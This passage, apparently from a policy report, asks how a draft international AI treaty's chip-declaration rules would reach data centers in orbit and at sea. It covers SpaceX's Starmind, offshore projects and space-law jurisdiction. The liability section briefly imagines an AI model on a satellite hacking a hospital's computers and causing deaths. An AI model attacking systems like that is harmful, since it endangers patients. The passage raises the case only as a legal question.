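- Radiators get much lighter. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, and the model assumes 175 or more. No one has flown radiators that good at the necessary scale.
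- Radiation is manageable. Google's chips did well in tests that simulated an altitude of 550 kilometers, but Forethought thinks chips at 800 to 1,000 kilometers would probably degrade within one or two years, even with shielding. Starmind's highest approved band is in that range.
- There is no transformative AI, which could change both the demand for computing and the speed of engineering.

Launch cost matters more than any of these, and it depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought estimates that if SpaceX can fly each booster and each upper stage ten times, a flight would cost about $14 million, or $93 per kilogram with 150 tons of cargo.

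When Forethought published the model, SpaceX had never recovered an upper stage for reuse. Kennedy (2026) reports in *Is Starmind Realistic?* that Starship has since put 26 Starlink satellites into orbit, on September 28, and that the launch tower caught a returning upper stage in mid-November. The next challenge is to fly the same stage again quickly and cheaply.

Forethought concludes that orbital data centers are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could account for much of the new capacity in the 2030s. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030.

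Andrew McCalip, a space engineer, is more skeptical. *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal* reports his baseline estimate of $42.4 billion for one gigawatt in orbit, almost three times the cost on the ground. That implies a ground cost of about $15 billion, less than Forethought's estimate for the computing hardware alone, so the two estimates must include different costs. Both show that orbit is more expensive today.

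Olivier de Weck, a professor of astronautics at MIT, told NPR that a 100-megawatt data center in space was feasible, but "certainly not in three years". According to IBM, the research firm Gartner expects no practical applications "for decades, if ever". Gartner's forecast looks too strong after Starship's last two flights, but de Weck's view is compatible with Forethought's.

The launch schedule is another reason for doubt. SpaceX cites 70 kilowatts per ton for its satellites, which implies that each weighs about two tons. A Starship could then carry about 75 by weight. According to Forethought, the Federal Aviation Administration's site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year. At that rate, SpaceX would need about nine years to launch the first 100,000 satellites and more than 90 to launch a million. Regulators could raise the cap, but the increase would have to be large.

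### How much computing one satellite holds

SpaceX lists 120 kilowatts of computing per satellite on average, and 150 at peak. For comparison, the solar panels of the International Space Station produce about 100 kilowatts on average.

At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a Starmind satellite holds about 120 H100-equivalents. That is 7.5 times MIRI's threshold, so each satellite would be a covered chip cluster by itself.

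If SpaceX ever finished its Starmind constellation, it would hold 120 million H100-equivalents and use 120 gigawatts, a power figure that Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) also gives. That is about 600 times the capacity of Google's Omaha site and more than the roughly 100 gigawatts of data centers that forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by 2030. All the AI chips in use in 2026 together draw much less power and provide less computing than Starmind would.

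Converge Digest calculates that a much smaller number of satellites, about 2,200 at a slightly higher 135 kilowatts each, would match the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis. SpaceX launched more than 2,200 Starlink satellites in 2025.

These figures are probably too low, because they are based on one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is fair for H100s, but SpaceX plans to use newer chips. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the first Starmind satellite would use a version of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 of its latest AI chips. NVIDIA also advertises up to 25 times the AI performance of an H100 for its Space-1 Vera Rubin module, according to Techstrong.it. Such figures usually describe performance on the most favorable task, so 25 is best treated as an upper limit.

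| Assumption | One satellite | 100,000 satellites (2035 deadline) | One million satellites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 kW at 1 kW per H100-equivalent | 120 | 12 million | 120 million |
| 72 new chips, each equal to one H100 | 72 | 7.2 million | 72 million |
| 72 new chips, each equal to 25 H100s | 1,800 | 180 million | 1.8 billion |

Even the middle row's unrealistically low figure would put a satellite well above the threshold. The result also holds across several changes to the design. In the spring, Musk showed a satellite with solar arrays about 180 meters across. The version that SpaceX unveiled in June measures 70 meters, as Quartz (2026) reported. Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* reports that Musk raised the power in July to about 160 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak to accommodate the full rack, although SpaceX's page lists the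 lower figures.

One satellite could also train a model on its own, since the chips in a rack have fast connections to each other. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, 120 H100-equivalents would reach the draft treaty's lower limit on training, 10^22 operations, in about 23 hours, and the upper limit, 10^24, in about 97 days. Slow links between satellites may keep the largest training runs on the ground, but a single satellite could still exceed the treaty's limits.

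Newer chips matter most for small satellites. With chips that do a little more than twice as much per kilowatt as an H100, an 8-kilowatt satellite like the planned Starcloud-2 would cross the threshold too. If NVIDIA's figure of 25 held for the calculations a treaty measured, a single Space-1 module would be enough. Unless negotiators raised the threshold over time, states would have to declare more and more ordinary satellites that carry an AI chip.

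## Data centers on ships, on platforms and under water

There is already far more AI hardware under the sea than in orbit. A facility off Shanghai has 2.3 megawatts of power, enough for about 2,000 H100-equivalents at one kilowatt each. Several companies plan floating data centers in harbors, and a startup in Oregon is about to launch a vessel filled with chips that will move around the Pacific without an anchor.

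For a treaty, the most important fact about each of these data centers is its distance from shore. A state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometers) from its coast, and the state is sovereign there almost as it is on land. Its exclusive economic zone extends from there to as far as 200 nautical miles from the coast, and in that zone the state has economic rights but not sovereignty. The high seas lie beyond that.

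### On the seabed

Microsoft began studying underwater data centers in 2015 through a research effort, Project Natick. In 2018 it lowered a sealed vessel with 864 servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, in about 36 meters of water. The vessel contained nitrogen instead of air, and for two years nobody touched the machines.

The underwater servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of comparable servers on land. Picano and Niyato, in *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing*, attribute this mainly to the nitrogen inside the vessel and the absence of people. Kshetri (2026), in *AI’s land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, adds that Microsoft is still studying the reasons. But nobody could replace or upgrade a server without raising the whole vessel.

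Microsoft ended the project in 2024 and didn't say why. According to Kshetri, outside analysts have suggested environmental permits and the need for faster upgrades as reasons. The vessel lay near the islands and had a cable to shore, so it was almost certainly in British territorial waters.

The Chinese company HiCloud has turned the idea into a business. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* dates HiCloud's first commercial cluster, off the island of Hainan, to 2023. Its cluster off Shanghai started running in February 2026 and officially entered full operation in May.

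Press reports give different sizes for the Shanghai facility. Data Center Frontier describes it as a working 24-megawatt data center, but that figure is for the whole two-phase project, which has a budget of 1.6 billion yuan (about $226 million). Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026) reports that only the first phase is running, with one module and 2.3 megawatts. In June, Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) said that construction of the second phase would begin later in the year. In November, *关乎算力基建的关键领域，中国专利占全球样本的80%* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, still gave 2.3 megawatts for the first phase and 24 for the overall plan.

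The structure is more like an oil platform than like Natick's capsule. A steel frame stands on piles in the seabed and holds a 1,950-ton cylindrical cabin under water, with four floors of server racks inside. The power equipment is on a platform above the surface, which Caixin Global says makes maintenance much cheaper.

The wind supply is also a little less direct than the publicity suggests. Cables run from a neighboring wind farm to the servers, but according to Caixin Global, HiCloud buys the electricity through the state grid at the standard commercial rate, more than twice what it would cost directly from the wind farm. Zhang reports that more than 95% of the electricity is renewable. The facility can also draw on the onshore grid and diesel generators.

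In *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center*, Cheng (2026) puts the site about 10 kilometers offshore, while Seetao puts it at 13 kilometers. Both distances are well inside China's territorial sea.

More Chinese projects are likely. The team behind the Shanghai facility wants to deploy modules of 5 to 7 megawatts elsewhere on the coast. In late November, Guangdong province published a computing plan that supports exploring seabed data centers near the Pearl River estuary, as 钛媒体's *广东：支持珠江口西岸都市圈地区探索海底数据中心建设* reported. These would also be close to shore, but the patent researchers cited by 凤凰网 expect the Chinese industry to move gradually into the deep sea.

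Outside China, most underwater data center projects are still at the planning stage. The South Korean city of Ulsan is planning one for more than 100,000 servers. In the United States, DeepGreen has applied for permits to study sites off Eastport, Maine, and in Alaska's Cook Inlet, where tidal turbines would supply the power.

### In harbors and rivers

Floating data centers are attractive because a shipyard can build them while developers on land are still waiting for a site. Most current designs would stay moored in a port or river.

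Japan has the most projects of this kind. In March 2026 the shipping company NYK and its partners began testing a containerized data center on a small floating platform with solar panels and batteries at Yokohama's Osanbashi Pier. The test will run until about March 2027 and should show how well the equipment withstands salt and vibration. The consortium has since developed a concept for larger facilities moored alongside port quays. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) reports that the consortium sees this as a step toward sites farther offshore, where access, data links and independent power are still major problems.

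Another Japanese shipping company, Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, is working with Hitachi on converting second-hand ships into data centers. Operations could begin in 2027 at the earliest. A converted ship would stay in port and take its electricity from the shore or from a separate power vessel. In Singapore, where land is scarce, the infrastructure company Keppel has started building a four-story floating data center that it plans to open in 2028.

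The largest plan with a definite location is for two floating units of 50 megawatts each on a river in Texas. Together they could hold up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, about half as many as Google's Omaha site. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, expects to receive the order, but Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) reports that nobody has signed the contract and that the American developer, Mousterian, must find a tenant first. No large floating data center is operating yet.

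Once the Texas units arrived, they would be inside American territory, and declaring them would be as straightforward as declaring a warehouse on the bank. The voyage from the Korean shipyard is harder to cover. If Samsung Heavy installed the chips before departure, a very large, though presumably switched-off, cluster would cross the high seas. If the treaty required declarations only every 90 days, the voyage could easily fall between two of them.

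Moored data centers also keep some ability to leave. A converted ship may still have its engines, and a tug can move a barge. Installing the Shanghai cabin, by contrast, required a crane vessel, and the crew lowered it at 0.1 meters per minute.

### On the open ocean

Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, wants to run AI computing in parts of the ocean that no cable reaches. Its "nodes" are steel vessels that float upright, with most of the structure below the surface. Waves push seawater up a long tube into a reservoir, and the water then runs through a turbine. The electricity powers AI chips on board, and the node sends the results to shore by satellite.

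The nodes use waves to propel themselves, so they need steering but no engine. They also have no anchor. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, says this spares the company permits and undersea cables. If so, the usual building and grid paperwork won't exist.

Investors are funding floating data centers. Panthalassa raised $140 million in May 2026 in a round led by the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, and more than $300 million over the year, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026). The company opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, in November.

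The hardware is at an earlier stage. Prototypes in 2021 and 2024 tested power generation, computing and navigation. The next prototype, Ocean-3, is 170 feet long and will generate about 30 kilowatts. By early December it had reached its last stop before going to sea. Ocean-4, the first commercial model, should follow in 2027 with about 200 kilowatts.

OPB says the nodes float hundreds of miles from shore, and InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект на воді. У Тихому океані розгорнуть мережу плавучих дата-центрів* (2026) reports that the company intends to use international waters in the Pacific. "Hundreds of miles" could mean either side of the 200-nautical-mile line (230 ordinary miles), and a node that steers itself toward good waves might cross it repeatedly.

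The Scottish company Mocean Energy has similar plans. It tested a wave-powered generator at sea for 13 months, and the unit produced about 10 kilowatts, enough to run ten H100s. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reports that Mocean now wants to supply 500 kilowatts of computing per node and to group nodes into clusters of up to 200, or 100 megawatts. Its chief executive hopes to deploy a gigawatt within five years, which is ambitious given the trial unit's output.

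Aikido Technologies, in San Francisco, has designed a data center that falls between the coastal facilities and the free-floating ones. It would build 10 to 12 megawatts of computing into the base of a floating wind turbine. Aikido planned to launch a 100-kilowatt test unit in Norway in 2026 and aims for a commercial platform off the British coast in 2028. Floating turbines suit deep water, which is often farther from shore, so the commercial platform could become the first large data center in an exclusive economic zone.

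### What limits their size

The main constraint is power. A data center near the coast can connect to the grid, but laying a cable far out to sea is expensive. Bryson Robertson, who directs an energy institute at the University of Victoria, told the Wall Street Journal that the cable can use up a project's budget before anyone has shown that the technology works. Open-ocean designs therefore generate their own electricity.

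Wave power varies with every swell and with the weather. Several generators can share power to smooth out the differences, but a single node has to manage all the variation itself. It can store energy in batteries or slow its chips when the sea is calm. Picano and Niyato describe a patent for using the computing load to regulate the turbine.

Without a cable, the node also depends on satellites for its data. As with data centers in orbit, these links are good enough for inference, but Data Center Frontier considers them poorly suited to training frontier models.

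Repairs depend on the weather. Using figures from a North Sea wind farm, Picano and Niyato report that ordinary crew boats could reach the turbines about 65% of the time, larger service vessels 84% and helicopters 91%. In January, no one could reach them for up to five days at a time. Swapping a computing module is harder than delivering a technician, because a crane must lift the module while the ship and the platform are both moving. No one has yet shown that a robot can make the swap at sea.

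Salt water corrodes metal, and marine growth covers the surfaces that release heat. A sealed pod can protect the servers from most of this, but operators have to recover the pod to replace them. A platform with removable modules is easier to upgrade but has more openings and connectors exposed to the sea. The choice matters because an offshore structure can last for decades, while AI chips may be obsolete within a few years.

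The projects that could hold tens of thousands of chips are the ones with a cable to land. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes proposals ranging from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts. Matching the 237 megawatts of Google's Omaha site would take about 1,200 Ocean-4 nodes.

Even nodes this small could be covered by MIRI's draft, however. If Ocean-3 spent a little more than half of its 30 kilowatts on AI chips, it could run more than 16 H100-equivalents and would be a covered chip cluster. An Ocean-4 node that used all its power for chips could run about 200. At the speed MIRI assumes, it would reach the draft's lower limit on training in 14 hours and the upper one in about 58 days. The real times would be longer, since communications and steering also need power and the waves won't always supply the full amount.

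### Are most of them in territorial waters?

If most offshore data centers are within a coastal state's territorial sea, the host state can declare them under a treaty much as it would declare buildings. The main current projects are as follows, with computing capacity again estimated at one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Project | Location | Zone | Status, December 2026 | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
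| HiCloud, Hainan | Near the coast | Probably territorial waters | Operating | Unclear |
| HiCloud, Shanghai, first phase | 10 to 13 km offshore | Territorial waters | Operating | About 2,000 |
| NYK, Yokohama | At a pier | Port | Test | Unclear, one container |
| Keppel, Singapore | Singapore's own waters | Territorial or port waters | Under construction | Unclear |
| Samsung Heavy, Texas | River | Inland | No order signed | Up to 100,000 |
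| Aikido, Britain | Off the coast | Undecided | Design | 10,000 to 12,000 per platform |
| Panthalassa Ocean-3 | Pacific, possibly hundreds of miles out | Exclusive economic zone or high seas | About to launch | Up to 30 |
| Mocean | Far offshore | Exclusive economic zone or high seas | Design | Up to 500 per node |

The claim holds for today's facilities. The three in operation are in port or near the coast, as Natick was, although the Hainan entry is based on the facility's general location, not a measured distance. No data center of any size is known to operate on the high seas.

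That sample is very small and could soon change. One successful launch by Panthalassa would be enough to put a cluster above MIRI's threshold outside territorial waters. If the company then mass-produces the nodes, most offshore data centers by number could be far from land within a few years, even while most offshore computing stays close to shore.

A data center connected to shore by cable could also be outside territorial waters. Some wind farms in the North Sea send their power ashore from much more than 12 nautical miles out, and a data center could be connected the same way. This would be expensive but technically feasible.

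### Two data centers meant to escape the law

None of the companies above presents its project as a way to avoid regulation, though Panthalassa's investors like the lack of permit requirements. Two earlier ventures did, and they still come up in discussions of computing at sea.

HavenCo was a hosting company that opened in 2000 on Sealand, a platform about six nautical miles off the coast of Suffolk, England. The British military had built the platform as an anti-aircraft fort in the Second World War and later abandoned it. Roy Bates, who ran a pirate radio station, took it over in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality in 1967. British territorial waters then ended three nautical miles from shore. In 1968 an English court decided that it had no jurisdiction over shots fired from the platform. No state has recognized Sealand.

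HavenCo offered to host anything, with a few exceptions such as child pornography and spam. Journalists loved it, but it attracted only a handful of customers, mostly online casinos. The company never filled the fort with servers as planned, and its connection to the mainland was slow and unreliable. One of the founders, Ryan Lackey, left in 2002 after a dispute with the Bates family, which took over the business. By the end of 2008 HavenCo's website was offline.

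HavenCo's legal premise was already doubtful when the company opened, because Britain had extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles in 1987 and the British government considered the servers to be in British waters. The government never needed to test this in court, because the company failed for commercial reasons.

The second venture, the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, never existed. An entity called Del Complex announced it in the fall of 2023 as a barge in international waters with 10,000 H100s and its own armed guards. Each barge was supposed to become a sovereign state, beyond the reach of what Del Complex called draconian AI regulation. The announcement came shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI and around the time of an international AI safety summit in Britain.

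Techopedia's *An Independent AI Nation in the Sea to Bypass Regulations* reports that many technology outlets covered the barge as a real project. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* explained the plan at length but concluded that the company probably wasn't real. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who now works on AI, asked Del Complex on Twitter how the barge's gas turbines and batteries would work together.

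Techopedia found that the pictures were altered photographs of the Estrella del Mar III, a floating power plant that Siemens Energy built for the Dominican Republic. Del Complex's online store sold employee badges whose QR codes led only to the company's home page. On social media, Del Complex described itself as an "alternate reality corporation". It remains unclear whether it was satire, an art project or an advertisement.

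The power supply was another clue. The 10,000 H100s would need about 10 megawatts around the clock, and Techopedia describes the barge's supposed energy grid as fully solar. A solar panel in a sunny place averages perhaps 40 watts per square meter over day and night, so the barge would have needed about 25 hectares of panels, or roughly 35 soccer fields.

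## Which state answers for a data center in orbit

The United States answers for SpaceX's Starmind, the largest planned system, under every rule of space law. SpaceX is an American company that launches its satellites from American soil and controls them from there, and the United States normally enters them in its register.

It gets harder once a second country is involved. Space law has separate rules on which state must supervise an operator, which states pay for damage and which state keeps jurisdiction over the satellite, and these can turn out to be different states. The basic rules are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. The Liability Convention of 1972 and the Registration Convention of 1975 fill in the details. (The United Nations (2002) has published all three in one volume.)

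### Orbit is nobody's territory

Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state can acquire any part of outer space by claiming, using or occupying it. A million American satellites would not make their orbits American territory, and the United States could not forbid a foreign company to put a data center next to them.

States can still regulate the people who control objects in orbit. The space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, points out that almost all space activities are controlled remotely from Earth. A government can make rules for anyone who controls them from its territory, and for its own nationals anywhere, but not for orbit as a place. The members of an AI treaty could likewise regulate their own operators and satellites, but they couldn't close low Earth orbit to a non-party's chips.

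(States have never agreed on the altitude at which outer space begins. Von der Dunk sees growing support for 100 kilometers. Starmind's lowest orbits are five times as high, so the question doesn't matter here.)

### The state that must supervise

Article VI was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies too. Companies may operate there, but states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including private activities, which require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

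This rule is stricter than ordinary international law, under which a state doesn't directly answer for what its companies do. The state is responsible for its companies' compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which contains nothing about AI. But Article III of that treaty requires states to follow international law in general in their space activities. If a member of an AI treaty let one of its companies ignore the AI treaty in orbit, other members could argue that the state had violated both treaties.

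The treaty does not define "national activities" or "the appropriate State". Suppose a company incorporated in Luxembourg runs computing satellites from a control room in Texas, and an Indian rocket launched them from India. Lawyers have proposed at least three ways to identify the responsible state.

One is the operator's nationality, which leads to Luxembourg. It is easy to look up, but a company can choose where to incorporate.

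Another reading places the duty to declare on the state from which the satellites are operated, here the United States. The American government could send someone to the control room, so the duty would fall on a state with actual power over the satellites. However, a company can move its control room or divide the work among several countries.

The remaining candidate is India, as the launching state. The argument for choosing it is that a state should supervise a satellite if it may have to pay for damage the satellite causes. But once the satellite has separated from the rocket, the Indian government has no practical way to influence what the chips do.

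Most states now combine the first two readings. According to von der Dunk, "national activities" has come to mean activities carried out from a state's territory or by its citizens and companies. It arguably also includes activities involving ships, aircraft or space objects on the state's register. So Luxembourg and the United States would both be responsible for the satellites, while India would answer mainly for the launch.

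That reading leaves few activities without a responsible state, but when two states are responsible, the treaty has no rule for deciding which is the "appropriate" one. Luxembourg and the United States could both require a license, or each could assume the other had already reviewed the activity.

### The states that pay

Under Article VII, which the Liability Convention repeats in more detail, four kinds of state count as launching states:

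- the state that launches the object
- the state that procures the launch
- the state from whose territory the launch takes place
- the state whose facility is used

One launch can have several launching states. If Japan's space agency buys a flight from an American company that launches from New Zealand, Japan has procured the launch and New Zealand has provided the territory. The United States probably counts as well, because an American company carried out the launch. Governments have taken different positions on whether a state "procures" a launch when only a private company from that state pays for it.

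Launching states are jointly liable, so a victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. They must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if nobody was at fault, but a state pays for damage to another satellite only if it or someone it answers for was at fault.

These rules were written for falling debris and collisions, but an orbital data center could also cause harm through a cyberattack. Suppose an AI model on a satellite broke into a hospital's computers and patients died. The convention defines damage as including loss of life, and it doesn't explicitly require a physical impact. A victim's government could argue that a space object had caused damage on the surface of the Earth, which would make every launching state liable regardless of fault. Most governments would probably reject this and say that the operator, not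 the satellite, caused the harm. No claim of this kind has tested the wording.

The conventions also have no procedure for a state to stop being a launching state. It remains one even if the satellite changes owners or the company that built the satellite goes bankrupt. Launching states therefore have a financial interest in what happens to a data center they helped launch, but no automatic right to information about it.

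### The state of registry

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object retains "jurisdiction and control" over it in space. Von der Dunk calls this jurisdiction quasi-territorial, because the state can treat the satellite a little like its own territory. This jurisdiction is the strongest reason to think the duty to declare in MIRI's draft treaty extends to satellites.

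The Registration Convention allows only one state of registry for each object, and it must be a launching state. If an object has several launching states, they decide together which one registers it. They can also make a separate agreement about jurisdiction and control.

"Control" in Article VIII refers to a legal right, but in practice whoever can send commands to the satellite controls it. Von der Dunk thinks jurisdiction through the register matters mostly for missions with people aboard. For an uncrewed satellite, he considers a state's authority over the operators on the ground more effective. The state of registry may therefore not always know enough to make a good declaration.

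The state of registry has to pass the following information to the United Nations, which keeps a public register:

- the launching state or states
- a designator or registration number
- the date and place of launch
- basic orbital parameters: the time per orbit, its tilt, and its highest and lowest points
- the object's general function

The UN register covers only one of the details that MIRI's draft would require, the location, and it does so only approximately, since a satellite can change its orbit later. It doesn't include the owner, the operator, the chips or the power supply.

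States often describe a space object's "general function" in broad terms. The United States has for years used a few stock descriptions, one of which covers practical uses of space technology such as weather and communications. An orbital data center could be listed under that description, which would not indicate that it carried any chips.

States must supply the information "as soon as practicable", which can mean months after launch. They may add more. Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, they also agree to inform the UN and the public about the nature and conduct of their space activities, but only as far as "feasible and practicable". A government that wanted to keep its computing satellites private could easily say that more detail wasn't practicable.

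The Registration Convention leaves each state free to decide what its national register contains, so a government could start recording chips there without amending any treaty.

### When the answers come apart

**Joint launches.** SpaceX regularly launches dozens of satellites from several countries on one rocket. The United States is a launching state for all of them because they leave from its territory, but it generally leaves foreign satellites for their owners' governments to register. This works well if those governments register them, but the convention has no fallback if the governments can't agree. A nonbinding 2007 UN General Assembly resolution recommends that the state responsible for a satellite's operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty register it.

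**Hosted payloads.** A satellite can carry equipment that belongs to someone else. Suppose a Canadian satellite carries a server that a French company owns and runs from Paris. The conventions count a space object's components as part of the object, so Canada, as the state of registry, has jurisdiction over the server too. Under Article VIII, the French company still owns it, and on the usual reading of Article VI, running it is also a French national activity. The Canadian government would have the clearest duty to declare the server, but the French government could more easily find out what the server was doing.

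Hosting can also create a covered cluster by accident. If three companies each put six H100s on the same satellite, each company is well below MIRI's threshold of 16, but together they exceed it. Someone would have to add up the chips, and at present only the satellite's operator could do that.

**Unregistered satellites.** According to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, states have registered roughly 88% of satellites and other spacecraft. Some of the rest are overdue for registration, and others are unregistered because no government has accepted the task. If a satellite has no state of registry, no state has jurisdiction over it under Article VIII, but the operator's state is still responsible under Article VI and can give the company orders. A treaty that tied declarations to the register alone would miss these satellites.

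Radio filings can involve yet another state. As von der Dunk explains, a private operator can't request frequencies from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates them, so a government has to do it. This is usually the government of the country where the operator is based, but in 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in connection with a startup whose main offices were elsewhere. The arrangement resembles a shipowner's choice of a flag of convenience, but filing for frequencies doesn't make a state the state of registry.

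### Satellites sold in orbit

An owner can sell a satellite while it is in orbit by giving the buyer the command codes. Governments have handled such sales before, with different results.

When Hong Kong returned from British to Chinese rule on July 1, 1997, four communications satellites moved from the British register to the Chinese one: AsiaSat-1, AsiaSat-2, Apstar-1 and Apstar-1A. Chinese rockets had launched all four from China, so China was already a launching state and could become their state of registry under the Registration Convention.

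The Netherlands faced a harder case in 1998, when Intelsat, then an intergovernmental satellite organization, transferred several satellites in orbit to a new Dutch company, New Skies Satellites. The Netherlands had not launched the satellites or procured their launch, and they had not been launched from its territory or facilities.

In 2003 the Dutch government told the United Nations that it was neither a launching state nor the state of registry for the satellites, but that it accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI. It also claimed jurisdiction and control over them under Article VIII.

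The Dutch claim to jurisdiction and control is hard to reconcile with Article VIII, which gives both to the state of registry, and the Netherlands said it was not that state. But the Dutch position makes practical sense, because the Dutch government could license and supervise New Skies and no other government was better placed to do so. The Netherlands later set up a national register with two parts, one for objects it must report under the Registration Convention and another for objects it supervises but didn't launch.

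The Dutch approach is the more useful precedent for an AI treaty, because the buyer of an orbital data center could be from a state that had no part in the launch. It shows that the buyer's state can choose to accept responsibility, but it does not establish that the state must do so or that the seller's state loses jurisdiction when the sale closes. The 2007 resolution recommends that states tell the UN when supervision of a satellite changes, including the date and the new operator, but this is also voluntary.

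| Satellite | Who must supervise it? | Who is liable? | Who has jurisdiction under Article VIII? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American, launched from Florida | United States | United States | United States |
| Canadian, launched from Florida | Canada | United States, probably Canada | Canada, if it registers the satellite |
| The same, with a French server aboard | Canada, and France for the server | United States, probably Canada, possibly France | Canada |
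| Canadian, launched from Florida, never registered | Canada | United States, probably Canada | No state |
| American, sold in orbit to a Dutch company | Netherlands | United States | United States by the text, the Netherlands by its own reasoning |

### What the FCC reviewed for Starmind

So far, the FCC has done most of the responsible state's supervision of Starmind.

The FCC reviewed radio frequencies, orbits, the deployment schedule and the disposal of dead satellites. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists spectrum restrictions and safeguards against interference among the conditions of the authorization. None of the reported conditions concerns the satellites' chips or what SpaceX and its customers may run on them.

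The license doesn't prevent hardware changes either. According to a notice the FCC (2026) published in February, SpaceX plans to design and operate different versions of its satellites in different orbits. It could put much faster chips in later versions without changing the number of licensed satellites.

The FCC held that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, as *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* reports. It had already voted to exempt satellite licensing from reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) describes objections from environmental groups and astronomers, who were concerned about pollution, debris and the night sky.

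The American Astronomical Society replied that the FCC should consider the effects on telescopes "in the absence of another licensing agency" that could. No other licensing agency could consider AI either. The FCC regards the brightness of satellites as outside its jurisdiction, so it is unlikely to claim authority over the training of AI models.

The FCC's authority also depends on the use of radio, and orbital data centers need little radio. SpaceX plans to carry most of Starmind's data by laser. The international table of radio frequencies ends at 275 gigahertz, according to von der Dunk, while the infrared lasers common in communications have a frequency about 700 times higher. Operators still need a license for the radio they use to send commands to a satellite, but that license covers less of what the satellite does than it would for an ordinary communications satellite.

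Other countries have even less say. The first Starmind satellites would fly just below some Canadian ones, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, Canada could request consultations if it expected harmful interference, but it couldn't veto the project. A request based on what the satellites compute, rather than on the risk of a collision or radio interference, would be hard to justify.

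### Does any American agency authorize orbital computing?

No American agency appears to license orbital computing as such. President Trump's August 2025 executive order on competition in the commercial space industry gave the Department of Commerce 150 days to propose a process for authorizing missions that Article VI covers but existing rules don't clearly govern.

An orbital data center could be one of these "novel" missions, but a company could argue that it is just a satellite with an unusual payload and needs only the FCC's license. A proposal doesn't give the department the power to refuse a mission. Granting that power would probably require an act of Congress. The order also aimed to speed up approvals, so companies had reason to expect a light process.

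In July the FCC (2026) moved in the same direction, announcing that it was replacing its satellite licensing rules, Part 25, with a new Part 100. It called the result a "licensing assembly line", with modular applications and bright-line criteria for when an application serves the public interest. Only exceptional cases get a longer review.

One of the new rules could help with declarations by requiring operators to share data for tracking objects in space, which should make their satellites easier to locate. The announcement doesn't mention any new question about computing.

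The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) payload review could matter more. Before licensing a commercial launch, the FAA can object to the payload if launching it would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's international obligations. The review doesn't cover matters that the FCC or the Department of Commerce already regulates, but neither regulates orbital computing as an activity.

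If the United States joined an AI treaty, the FAA could use the last ground to block the launch of an undeclared cluster, arguing that it would violate an international obligation. This would also work for foreign satellites that used an American launch provider or launch site. But it wouldn't amount to continuing supervision, because the FAA reviews the payload once and an operator can change the software every day afterward.

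### Launches and sales under export rules

American export controls on AI chips don't fill this gap when a chip such as an H100 is launched on a satellite, because US law doesn't count launching a payload into space as exporting it. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover advanced chips and most commercial satellites, contain the same exclusion.

Sending the satellite to a foreign launch site is an export. A company launching an American AI rack from India would have to comply with the rules for shipping it there, a step it would avoid by launching from Florida.

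The regulations do cover some sales of satellites in orbit. An export occurs when someone in the United States transfers the registration, control or ownership of an ordinary commercial satellite to a person in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia, or to a national of one. For satellites that service or assemble other spacecraft, the rule applies to buyers from any foreign country.

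This leaves a large gap for sales to countries that aren't on the embargo list, such as the United Arab Emirates. Shipping a rack of advanced AI chips from California to Abu Dhabi generally requires a license, but selling an Emirati company an orbiting satellite that holds the same rack apparently doesn't count as an export under this provision. Because orbit isn't a country, the rules on moving goods between or within foreign countries don't fit well either.

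The sale would still require the FCC to approve the transfer of the satellite license, and the FCC can consult security agencies about a foreign buyer. A buyer might avoid a transfer by renting the computer. A foreign customer that rents all the computing capacity on a satellite, while the American owner continues to fly it, probably does not acquire control of the spacecraft. This matters a great deal for AI because the customer could use every chip.

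### China's permits and register

China regulates civil launches mainly through two sets of ministry rules from the early 2000s. They are older than the American rules now in force but deal more directly with ownership.

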